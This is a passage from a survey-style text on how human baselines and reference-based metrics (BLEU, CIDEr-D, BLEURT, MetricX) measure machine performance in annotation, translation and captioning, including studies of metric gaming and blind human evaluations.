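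Some recent papers report both how well a typical rater does and the higher limit for a model. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five raters choose between graphic designs, a randomly chosen rater agrees with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. The paper puts the practical limit for a model at 76.7%, assuming nobody can predict which way a 3–2 split will go. For correlations, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes the level a typical rater reaches from the higher ceiling for an ideal model, which would predict the population's average rating with no noise of its own.

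Many benchmarks combine several people's labels by majority vote and score systems against the result, which is easier to match than one person's labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures the effect with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Language models' agreement with the majority vote of human coders was 0.08 higher, on average, than their agreement with individual coders. Combining the models' own labels by majority vote raised their agreement with individual coders by 0.07.

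It is misleading to compare a system's agreement with a majority to one person's agreement with another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), for example, an LLM judge agreed with the majority of four annotators more closely than any two annotators agreed with each other, but its agreement with individual annotators was within the human range.

### Counterexamples and simulations

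In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen tried to find the origin of the idea that annotator agreement sets this limit. They quote six papers that state it, some by prominent researchers, but none cites a source. A professional literature search service could not find one either.

They then looked for counterexamples and found six papers describing 20 systems that scored higher than inter-annotator agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, spotting heart attacks in health records and detecting lies in recordings of trials. The median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

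The search selected for such cases, so it shows that they exist but not how common they are. The comparison is also uneven, because most of the papers measured systems by F1 and people by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and so is usually lower than raw agreement. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as when people mark phrases anywhere in a long text. Chance agreement is higher in tasks with a few fixed labels, so some of the 20 systems may be ahead because of the choice of measure.

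Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, removed this problem by simulating everything and using the same measure for people and models. Each item in their simulation is a number $x$ drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Two simulated annotators independently give it a positive label with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

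For instance, an item with $x=0.85$ gets a positive label 70% of the time, just like the rude comment. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learns from all these labels. Both annotators and the model then label 100 new items.

Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. Cohen's kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. The model had learned which label was more likely for each item and always gave that label, whereas the annotators often gave the less likely one.

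In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied four things: how consistent the annotators were, how much their standards differed, how much their labels depended on information the model lacked, and whether the model always chose the more likely label or chose at random in proportion to the labels' probabilities. The model beat the annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations.

The model's lead was larger when the annotators had different standards. If one annotator is lenient and the other strict, the model learns a standard in between, which is closer to each annotator's standard than those two are to each other. In one fairly realistic case, the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different standards, and the model lacked some of their information, but it still agreed with them more than they agreed with each other.

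In all eight combinations where the model lost, it lacked information that the annotators used. In seven of them it also chose its labels at random. In the eighth it chose the likelier label, but the annotators were highly consistent and had identical standards, so the model had too little noise to avoid to make up for the missing information. Until recently, most language systems also missed much of what people understand in a text and scored below inter-annotator agreement, which may be why the belief that this agreement is a ceiling lasted so long.

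The belief had practical downsides. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings from 2015. Its creators collected new ratings partly because systems had reached inter-annotator agreement on the older datasets, and they took this to mean that those datasets were exhausted. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, repeats the advice not to treat agreement as a hard ceiling.

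Each simulated item is defined by how likely annotators are to give each label, and no label is defined as correct. The experiments therefore show that a model can match people better than they match one another, but they cannot show that it is right more often than they are.

### From agreement to accuracy

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) ask whether patterns of agreement alone can show that a model is more accurate than the average person. They assume that each item has a correct label, but that nobody can look it up. Their method sets an upper limit on people's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's, and certifies the model as more accurate if its lower limit is above people's upper limit.

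The limit on people follows from the fact that two people who are both right must agree. Write $a_i$ for the accuracy of person $i$ and $\ell_i$ for the label that person gives. Xu and colleagues assume that people tend to be right on the same items, so that the chance that persons $i$ and $j$ are both right is at least $a_ia_j$. Their rate of agreement must then be at least $a_ia_j$ too. Averaging over all pairs of $K$ people and taking the square root gives a limit on their average accuracy $\bar a$:

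$$\bar a\ \le\ U=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}$$

For example, if people agree 58% of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 76%. The sum includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which inflates the limit when there are few people. Xu and colleagues therefore also compute a tighter limit that leaves those terms out.

The limit on the model is based on how often it agrees with the majority label, which many benchmarks report as accuracy. It assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. On those items, the model therefore agrees with the majority no more often than it gives the correct label. On the remaining items the majority is right, so the model is right whenever it agrees. Across all items, the model's rate of agreement with the majority cannot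 exceed its true accuracy.

Xu and colleagues applied the test to published results on two datasets. SST contains sentences from film reviews, labelled by how positive they are in either two or five categories. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the best model for each task.

| Task | Limit on people, tighter version | Limit on people, strict version | Model's agreement with the human label | Confidence that the model is better |
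|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two categories | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| SST, five categories | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | did not pass |
| SNLI | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The confidence figures allow for the limited number of test items and use the tighter version. Only the SNLI result is strong. The failure on five categories is weak evidence either way, because people's true accuracy may be far below the limit.

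Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues checked them on images with known answers. Ten people judged which colour or shape was most common in each of 100 generated pictures. When the majority was wrong about the shape, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time. But these models had learned to detect and count objects in generated pictures, not to reproduce people's answers. The SST and SNLI models learned from human labels, so they are much more likely to have learned people's mistakes.

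That matters when people share errors. Suppose a large pool of people answers yes-or-no questions. On 40% of the questions, 80% of people are right. On the other 60%, 80% share a misconception and are wrong. The average person is right $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2=44\%$ of the time. On every question, two people agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$, so the limit on people's accuracy is $\sqrt{0.68}$, or about 82%.

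A system that always gives the majority answer agrees with the majority 100% of the time, far above 82%, so it passes the test. But the majority is right on only 40% of the questions, so the system is less accurate than the average person.

The assumption about people holds in this example, because if one person is right on a question, the chance that another is right rises from 44% to 64%. The assumption about the system fails, because whenever the majority is wrong, the system gives the same wrong answer. Agreement data cannot be used to detect this failure. If the majority were right on every question, all the rates of agreement would be the same, but the system would be 100% accurate and the average person 80%.

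Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions can fail, for instance if annotators collude, and recommend checking them against some correct labels where possible. Annotators can also make the same error without colluding, for example if many of them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

### When removing noise makes answers more accurate

If 80% of people take the same side on each question, a system that copies the majority is more accurate than the average person when the majority is right on more than half of the questions. Otherwise it is equally or less accurate. Researchers need an external criterion, such as a diagnosis or the result of a game, to measure how often the majority is right.

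Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the diagnoses of 861 psychiatric patients. The hospitals and clinics that supplied the cases had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated the patients from least to most psychotic, using only their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores, without using the diagnoses.

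Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to one seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas still predicted better than the psychologists in 79% of the comparisons.

An equation in the paper shows where the gain comes from. The psychologist's correlation with the diagnoses is $r_a$ and the formula's is $r_m$:

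$$r_a=G R_e R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2},\qquad r_m=G R_e$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and $G$ measures how closely the psychologist's formula resembles that best sum. $R_s$ measures how closely the psychologist follows their own formula. $C$ measures any valid insight in the ratings that a weighted sum cannot capture.

On average, $G$ was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, which gives the formula a correlation of 0.31. The average $R_s$ was 0.77, so psychologists' departures from their own formulas lowered this to 0.24. Insights outside the formula added back only about 0.05. Tired or distracted psychologists rate the same scores differently on different days, and the formula removes that variation.

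Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to these averages did not improve on them, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. But a weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. Much of the difference reflects mistakes the psychologists shared, which neither averaging nor imitation could correct. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a formula that imitates judges will reproduce any misconceptions they share about the information. According to *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a later paper, even formulas that give every score equal weight beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes.

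In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in the kind of neural network that underlies language models. They trained three networks to predict the next move in records of human chess games, using only games by players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The networks could infer which moves were good only from the moves themselves and the results of the games.

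Such a network gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how a move is chosen from these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the network picks moves at random according to the probabilities. Close to 0, it nearly always picks the most probable move.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the others make three different mistakes, 20% each. A network that has learned these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost always at a temperature near 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting a network at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of the players it learned from, because its results are an average of theirs. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote, which can beat all the players.

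Near zero temperature, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around a 1500 level. Zhang and colleagues measured this by results in games against a chess engine, not by resemblance to human play. For the 1000 network, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

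The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves vary less in common positions and suggest that this left less noise to remove. Random mistakes may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not explain the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. If all the players overlook the same plan, a vote among them will not produce it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a follow-up paper, states that this kind of improvement requires people's errors to be uncorrelated. It also describes other ways a model can surpass its sources, such as combining the knowledge of different specialists.

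Zhang and colleagues report that lower temperatures also raised several language models' scores on SQuAD 2.0. The higher scores are weaker evidence of better answers, because a majority vote would raise exact match and F1 even if the majority were wrong.

### When disagreement is not noise

Both studies treat differences between people as something to remove. That is reasonable when a patient has one diagnosis or a position has a best move. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that it often makes no sense for language. People may reasonably disagree about whether a comment is toxic. If someone replies to "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent", it is unclear whether they mean yes or no. Plank calls differences like these, where more than one answer is plausible, *human label variation*, and distinguishes them from errors such as slips of attention. One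 project that Plank cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

On this view, a system that always gives the majority label discards information about what people think. Plank recommends publishing each annotator's labels and scoring systems on how well they predict the whole distribution. One way is to use *cross-entropy*, which penalises a system for giving a low probability to labels that people actually choose:

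$$-\sum_k p_k\log_2 q_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people who choose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability that the system gives it. Suppose one system gives the rude comment a 70% chance of being called rude and another gives it 99%. They tie on accuracy because both choose the majority label. The first scores 0.88 on cross-entropy, where lower is better, and the second scores 2.00. So ignoring the minority can put a system ahead on accuracy and behind on cross-entropy.

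It can be hard to tell plausible variation from error, and Plank describes this as an open problem. Most benchmarks probably contain both, and the difference affects what beating the human score means. If people disagree because some of them are careless, the consensus answer is likely to be better than a typical person's. If they describe the same photograph in different but equally good ways, the caption most similar to the others is more typical but no better.

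### Estimating the ceiling

Some recent work tries to estimate from people's labels how well any system could do. When the target is the label of one randomly chosen annotator, the lowest possible error on an item is 1 minus the share of people who choose the most popular label. For the rude comment, this is 30%, which corresponds to the consensus score of 70%.

Benchmarks often have only a few labels per item, and small samples make people look more unanimous than they are. If three people label the rude comment, they all agree 37% of the time and split two to one 63% of the time. Averaged over both cases, the most popular label in the sample has a 79% share, although the true figure is 70%.

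In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) shows how much this matters in GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labeled for emotion by about 3.4 annotators each. With the labels grouped into seven categories, a typical classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. Estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, so the choice of statistical method determines whether the classifier appears to have plenty of room to improve or none.

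Allowing for annotators' mistakes widens the range further. Across all the methods, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no system could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. Inoshita treats results above 100% as a sign that something is wrong with the estimate or the test, not that the classifier is superhuman. The only firm conclusion in the paper is that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

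Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that asking annotators for probabilities instead of single labels may not solve the problem, even if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the items given a 70% chance of being positive, 70% are positive. An annotator who gives every item a 50% chance in a dataset where half the items are positive is perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities imply that no system can do better than guessing, even if every item is easy. Ushio and colleagues offer a correction for tasks with two labels, which requires the probabilities to meet weaker conditions than earlier methods did.

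## Experiments on what the metrics reward

A text close to the consensus can outscore people. To find out which features of a text raise its score, several researchers have kept the test items, the references and the formula fixed and changed only the text they score.

### Human texts and machine texts

Caglayan and colleagues compared people and systems by leave-one-out scoring, and they left out one reference when scoring the systems too. The translation system was Google Translate. The video captions come from VATEX, which has ten captions per video in each language. Each cell gives the human score, then the system score.

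| Task | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 19.5 / 30.3 | 46.7 / 53.0 | 24.2 / 25.1 | 0.88 / 1.05 |
| Chinese-to-English translation | 38.2 / 41.8 | 59.5 / 59.5 | 33.1 / 32.6 | 2.20 / 2.13 |
| Video captions, English | 24.1 / 30.6 | 48.8 / 51.4 | 24.9 / 23.0 | 0.63 / 0.59 |
| Video captions, Chinese | 17.3 / 25.3 | 45.8 / 50.8 | 22.1 / 24.5 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

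The systems outscore humans on BLEU every time. An accurate but unusual phrase lowers the score, and a common one usually raises it. Systems that output probable words tend to write common phrases.

People still score slightly higher than the system on METEOR and CIDEr-D in two of the four tasks, probably because METEOR counts synonyms as matches, such as "sofa" for "couch", and CIDEr-D gives little weight to common phrases. On COCO, though, the system scores higher on all four metrics.

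Caglayan and colleagues found that Google Translate scored higher on BLEU than human translators. They collected no human ratings of these texts, so their results don't show that the machine translations were better, and they advise against using such comparisons to claim human parity.

### Replacing words

Caglayan and colleagues tested how much particular words contribute to a caption's score. They took one human caption for each COCO photograph, treated it as a system's output and scored it against the other four. They then replaced chosen words with a meaningless placeholder and scored the captions again.

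| Words replaced | Share of all words | BLEU | METEOR | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.95 | 24.41 | 0.896 |
| "people" | 0.61% | 19.53 | 24.24 | 0.878 |
| "man" | 1.21% | 19.11 | 23.66 | 0.859 |
| "a" | 16.7% | 9.20 | 20.03 | 0.490 |
| Random content words | 16.7% | 13.63 | 19.58 | 0.500 |

Replacing every "a" lowers BLEU about 26 times as much as replacing every "people", mostly because "a" is about 27 times as common. Each individual replacement lowers the score by nearly the same amount. BLEU does not weight words by how much they matter to the meaning, even though a reader can easily understand a caption with no articles, while a caption without "people" may have lost its subject.

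Losing "a" lowers BLEU even more than losing the same number of content words. One likely reason is that "a" nearly always matches a reference, while many content words didn't match to begin with. Another is that losing "a" breaks up more of the longer phrases that BLEU compares. All four of the four-word phrases in the caption "a man is riding a brown horse" include an "a", but only one includes "horse".

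The CIDEr-D score falls by nearly half whether we remove "a" or the content words. CIDEr-D gives the single word "a" almost no weight, but it also counts phrases such as "riding a brown", which weigh a lot because they are rare. BERTScore, which compares words by how a neural network represents them in context, is closer to a reader's priorities. Its score falls from 0.551 to 0.480 without "a" and to 0.413 without the content words.

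Errors in rare words lower the score very little. When Caglayan and colleagues replaced every word that occurs fewer than 30 times in the training captions, BLEU fell by 0.16 points. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered it by 0.33 points, about a thirtieth of the system's lead over people on COCO.

### One sentence for every video

Caglayan and colleagues also searched the training captions for the one sentence that would get the highest BLEU score if a system gave it for every test item. For MSVD, a set of short videos with up to 41 captions each, that sentence was "A man is playing". It scored 30.6 on BLEU, against 47.9 for the best real system at the time, and 23.4 on METEOR, just below the 24.3 of a neural captioning system from 2015.

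The BLEU score is this high for several reasons:

- The sentence's score on single words is 73.8, so about three of its four words appear somewhere in a typical video's pooled references.
- The full phrase counts as a match if just one of up to 41 people used it.
- Videos where nobody did are not fatal, because BLEU adds up matches over the whole test set before it takes the geometric mean.
- The brevity penalty depends on the reference closest in length, and among 41 captions there is usually a short one.

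The sentence scores only 0.15 on CIDEr-D, which averages over the references and discounts stock phrases like "a man is". The best system scores 0.78.

Using the same sentence for every input works much less well with fewer references and more varied material. On COCO, with five references, the best such sentence was "A pizza is sitting on top of a table", which scored 9.1 on BLEU against 34.4 for a strong system. The gap is smaller in dialogue because even good systems rarely match the references there. Replying "Where do you want to go?" to everything scored 3.8 on BLEU, compared with 4.5 for a trained baseline and 6.2 for the best system, and it beat the baseline on METEOR.

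### Few references and cautious systems

With too few references, a metric can also penalise correct answers, which matters particularly in grammatical error correction because a system can always leave a phrase alone. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, had crowdworkers correct 52 short sentences from learners' essays. From the spread of answers, they estimated that each sentence has an average of 1,351 corrections, including ones that nobody in the sample gave. On average, a sentence had only one or two corrections that at least 10% of people would choose, and these accounted for 37% of the corrections people make. Other annotators judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time.

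Choshen and Abend then simulated a perfect corrector, which always gives a valid correction and chooses among them as people do. With two references per sentence, it scored an F0.5 of only 42 out of 100, lower than two real systems scored on the CoNLL-2014 essays. The human score of 72.6 on the same essays used nine references. Even with 20 references, the perfect corrector would exactly match one of them on only about half of the sentences.

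Under these conditions it can pay to leave errors in the text. Suppose a system thinks a phrase is wrong. Let $p_d$ be the probability that it is wrong, $p_c$ the probability that the system's correction is valid, and $p_v$ the probability that a valid correction is among the references. Correcting the phrase earns credit with probability $p_cp_v$, and leaving it alone earns credit with probability $1-p_d$. The system does better by leaving it alone if

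$$p_c\,p_v<1-p_d$$

For example, let $p_d=0.8$, $p_c=0.6$ and $p_v=0.3$. Correcting earns credit 18% of the time and doing nothing earns it 20% of the time, although the phrase is probably wrong and the correction is probably good. If the references covered 70% of valid corrections, correcting would earn credit 42% of the time. But F0.5 also penalises corrections that match no reference. If that penalty is half the credit for a match, the expected gain from correcting falls to $0.42-0.58\times0.5=0.13$, which is again below the 0.2 for doing nothing.

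Real systems were indeed cautious. One annotator changed six words in each of 36 sentences, while no system changed that many in more than five sentences. Systems most often tried to correct errors with few possible fixes, such as plural endings and articles, and most often ignored poor word choices. For "This is especially to people who are overseas", one annotator wrote "especially true for" and the other wrote "especially relevant to". Several systems changed "to" to "for", but none supplied the missing adjective.

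The systems may have been unable to do better. To check, Choshen and Abend took one system's 100 best guesses for each sentence and picked the highest-scoring one. As they added references, the guesses they picked changed more words. So the system had found some valid corrections that scored no better than leaving the error in, because the references did not include them. They found similar effects in text simplification, where they estimated about twice as many valid outputs per sentence.

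### Training on the metric

Developers can also train a system to raise its score directly. A captioning model normally learns to predict the next word of human captions. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, added a second stage in which the model learns from its own CIDEr-D scores. For each photograph, the model writes one caption $\hat w$ by taking the most probable word at every step, and another caption $w$ by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. If the random caption scores higher, training makes it more probable, and if it scores lower, training makes it less probable. With $r$ for the CIDEr-D score and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the change is

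$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ \bigl(r(w)-r(\hat w)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(w)$$

The score $r$ depends only on the reference captions, so an accurate detail that no reference mentions does not raise it. Rennie and colleagues also tried the other metrics as training targets. In this table, CIDEr-D is again multiplied by 100.

| Training target | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
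| Next word only | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 | 90.9 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 | 94.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 | 97.7 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 | 80.5 |
| CIDEr-D | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 | 106.3 |

Each version did best on the metric it had trained on. Training on CIDEr-D raised all four scores, whereas training on METEOR lowered the other three. A combination of four models trained on CIDEr-D scored 114.7 on COCO's official test, where the human score is 85.4.

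The paper reports the researchers' own impressions but no human ratings. They thought all the models did about equally well on ordinary COCO photographs, despite large differences in score. On photographs of objects in odd places, they found that the training improved their better models. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual setting, one combination of models wrote "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" before the training and "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building" after it.

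The training also exploited a weakness in the metric. In early runs, much of the gain came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", which are common in the references and can earn points even when the caption breaks off after them. CIDEr-D's protections against gaming did not prevent this. Rennie and colleagues solved the problem by counting the end of a caption as a word, since human captions hardly ever end in "with a". *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) proposed a newer method for this kind of training.

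### Choosing outputs by the metric

A system can also aim for a high score without further training. Translation models have usually relied on *beam search*, which looks for the translation that the model considers most probable. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* instead draws many candidate translations $y_1,\dots,y_N$ from the model and uses them as references for one another. With a metric $u$, it picks

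$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y_i,y_j)$$

This is the candidate most similar, on average, to all the candidates, which makes it the consensus of the model's own outputs. Devlin and colleagues' program similarly picked a consensus of borrowed captions.

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) tested this on news articles with 1,000 candidates per sentence. They used two metrics, BLEU and BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings to compare a translation with a reference. Professional translators then marked the errors in each output. A major error counts as 5 and most minor ones as 1, so an error score of 1 is equivalent to one minor error per sentence.

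| Translation | BLEU, into German | BLEURT, into German | Errors, into German | BLEU, into English | BLEURT, into English | Errors, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 | 29.5 | 75.4 | 0.447 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 | 33.1 | 75.2 | 0.345 |
| Chosen by BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 | 33.3 | 75.0 | 0.323 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 | 28.4 | 78.2 | 0.272 |

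Beam search beat the human translation on BLEU by about 3 points in both directions. Its error score into German was five times as high as the human one. The human translation into English was the worst of all, and Freitag and colleagues found critical errors when they checked it. The machine therefore led on BLEU by a similar margin where its translation was much worse and where it was somewhat better, so outscoring a person on BLEU doesn't show which translation is better.

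Choosing translations by BLEURT reduced the error score for translation into German from 2.030 to 1.661 and raised the BLEURT score above the human translation's, but the error score was still more than four times the human level. With a smaller translation model, the same method raised BLEURT from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered professional translators' ratings from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6.

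Freitag and colleagues also tried picking the candidate with the highest score on an early version of COMET that compares a translation with its source, without a reference. The score rose from 36.0 to 60.6, far above the human translation's 39.7, but the translators' ratings fell from 4.47 to 4.05. Some of the chosen translations had little to do with the source. Minimum Bayes risk decoding offers some protection because such a translation resembles few of the other candidates.

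### Literal references

BLEU's advantage for machine translations also depends on how people write the references. Translators often follow the source's word order and vocabulary closely, a style called *translationese*, and translation systems tend to do the same. For a German sentence saying that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", beam search produced "with announcement", while two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue". A more literal reference would match the machine's version better.

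Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to reword existing German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. They then used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to compare BLEU's ranking of 22 systems with human raters' ranking. Tau was 0.72 with the original references and 0.79 with the reworded ones, even though raters had judged the reworded ones slightly less accurate. Adding a second ordinary reference to the original raised tau only to 0.75, presumably because both were in the same literal style.

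### Metrics that learn from human ratings

BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are all trained on human ratings of translations, so they can in principle score good but unusual wording highly. In the 2021 experiment, BLEURT scored the human translation above beam search output in both directions, though only by 0.2 points for translation into English. More recent results are mixed.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 candidate translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with various metrics. Choosing by MetricX, on which lower is better, improved the average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised the score on a version of COMET from 82.3 to 85.5, but lowered BLEU from 26.4 to 18.1. Professional-style error marking in six language pairs showed no general improvement over taking the most probable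 word at each step, and translations from Chinese into English were significantly worse. A different learned metric would not have revealed these failures, because learned metrics share many of the same biases.

In one example, a seller says that an item has not been shipped yet, but the candidate chosen using MetricX says that it is not in stock. This candidate reads well, and MetricX compares candidates with one another and not with the source, so a fluent mistake that many candidates share can score highest. Raters found significantly fewer errors when candidates were chosen by their average rank across many metrics. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this is because different metrics favour different bad translations.

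In all six language pairs, the raters also found fewer errors in Gemini's ordinary output than in the human references. Either the references were poor or Gemini had reached human quality on this material. In such cases, a metric may be right to score the machine's translation higher.

Readers and automatic metrics rank literary translations differently. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent novels with versions that a team of AI agents translated, reviewed and revised. Readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages. Over whole excerpts of about 8,000 words, they preferred it in 19 of 30 comparisons, which is not statistically significant. All the automatic metrics, including versions of COMET and MetricX, gave the AI versions higher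 scores. The readers judged how the English read, so their preferences do not show which version was more faithful to the original.

Two other papers point to literalness as a cause. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) reports that COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, gave Google Translate the highest score and the official translation the lowest, unlike the human judges. The paper suggests that COMETKiwi favoured Google Translate's more literal style and penalised material the official translation had added. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a finding that metrics of this kind favour literal translations of idioms.

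Learned metrics can therefore score machine text above human text even where people prefer the human version, although they do not always favour machine text. Developers can also raise the scores without improving the translations, so a comparison with people needs human judges. The organisers of WMT, the main annual translation contest, treat their automatic ranking as preliminary. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that it may favour systems tuned to the same metrics.

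## Blind human judgements of captions and summaries

Researchers can test whether readers prefer a system's output to a person's, or find it more accurate, by asking people to judge both without telling them which is which. Such tests are becoming less common in captioning, where Berger and colleagues found that the share of papers with any human evaluation has declined in recent years.

### The 2015 COCO contest

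The organisers of the 2015 COCO contest collected human judgements of the 15 most promising entries and of a set of human captions. *Show and Tell* lists the results, including those of the two teams that tied for first place among the systems.

| Measure | People | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged as good as or better than a human caption | 63.8% | 27.3% | 26.8% |
| Taken for a human caption | 67.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |
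| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.84 | 4.11 | 4.14 |
| Amount of detail, from 1 to 5 | 3.43 | 2.74 | 2.66 |
| Judged similar to a human description | 35.2% | 23.3% | 23.4% |

The first two measures decided the contest. On both, the systems should be compared with the human score, not 100%. When judges compared two human captions, they thought the second was better 36.2% of the time. When they compared Google's caption with a human one, they thought the human one was better 72.7% of the time. They mistook about a third of the human captions for machine output.

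The last measure comes closest to what CIDEr-D is meant to capture. Human captions scored 12 points higher on it than Google's, although Google's had the higher CIDEr-D score. So the CIDEr-D ranking differed from the judges' ranking on similarity to human descriptions as well as on quality.

*Microsoft COCO Captions* says the organisers hoped to add human evaluations every year. But in 2021, Kasai and colleagues complained that researchers were still justifying their metrics with human ratings of much older systems, such as the 2015 entries.

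### THumB

Kasai and colleagues therefore designed a new test, THumB, and applied it to their sample of 500 COCO photographs, each with one caption by a human and four by systems published between 2018 and 2021. The researchers shuffled the captions so raters did not know where each came from.

A caption gets two main scores from 1 to 5. Precision $P$ measures how accurate its information is, and recall $R$ measures how much of the important information in the picture it covers. (These are a rater's judgements, unlike the word counts of the same names in F1.) The total is

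$$\frac{P+R}{2}-\text{penalties}$$

with penalties for poor English, wordiness and inappropriate remarks about people's looks. One photograph shows an otter lying on sand beside two frisbees. The caption "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground" gets 3 for precision because the animal and the number of frisbees are wrong. Raters mentally correct such errors before they judge recall, so that a caption doesn't lose points twice for the same mistake. This one gets 4 for recall and 3.5 in total. "A otter is laying on the sand next to two frisbees" gets 5 and 4, minus 0.1 for "A otter", which makes 4.4. A caption such as "there is something on something" would get 5 for precision but only 1 for recall.

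| Captions | Precision | Recall | Total | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

The raters ranked the human captions first out of five, but CIDEr ranked them fourth. CIDEr ranked the four systems in the same order as the raters did, so a researcher who had checked the metric only on machine captions would have found no disagreement.

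The scores of individual captions show the same problem. CIDEr's correlation with the raters' totals was 0.33 for machine captions alone, but fell to 0.23 when human captions were included. BLEU's fell from 0.25 to 0.13.

One photograph shows a broken fire hydrant whose spray has made a rainbow:

| Caption | CIDEr | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: "A busted red fire hydrant spewing water all over a street creating a rainbow." | 120.5 | 5 | 5 |
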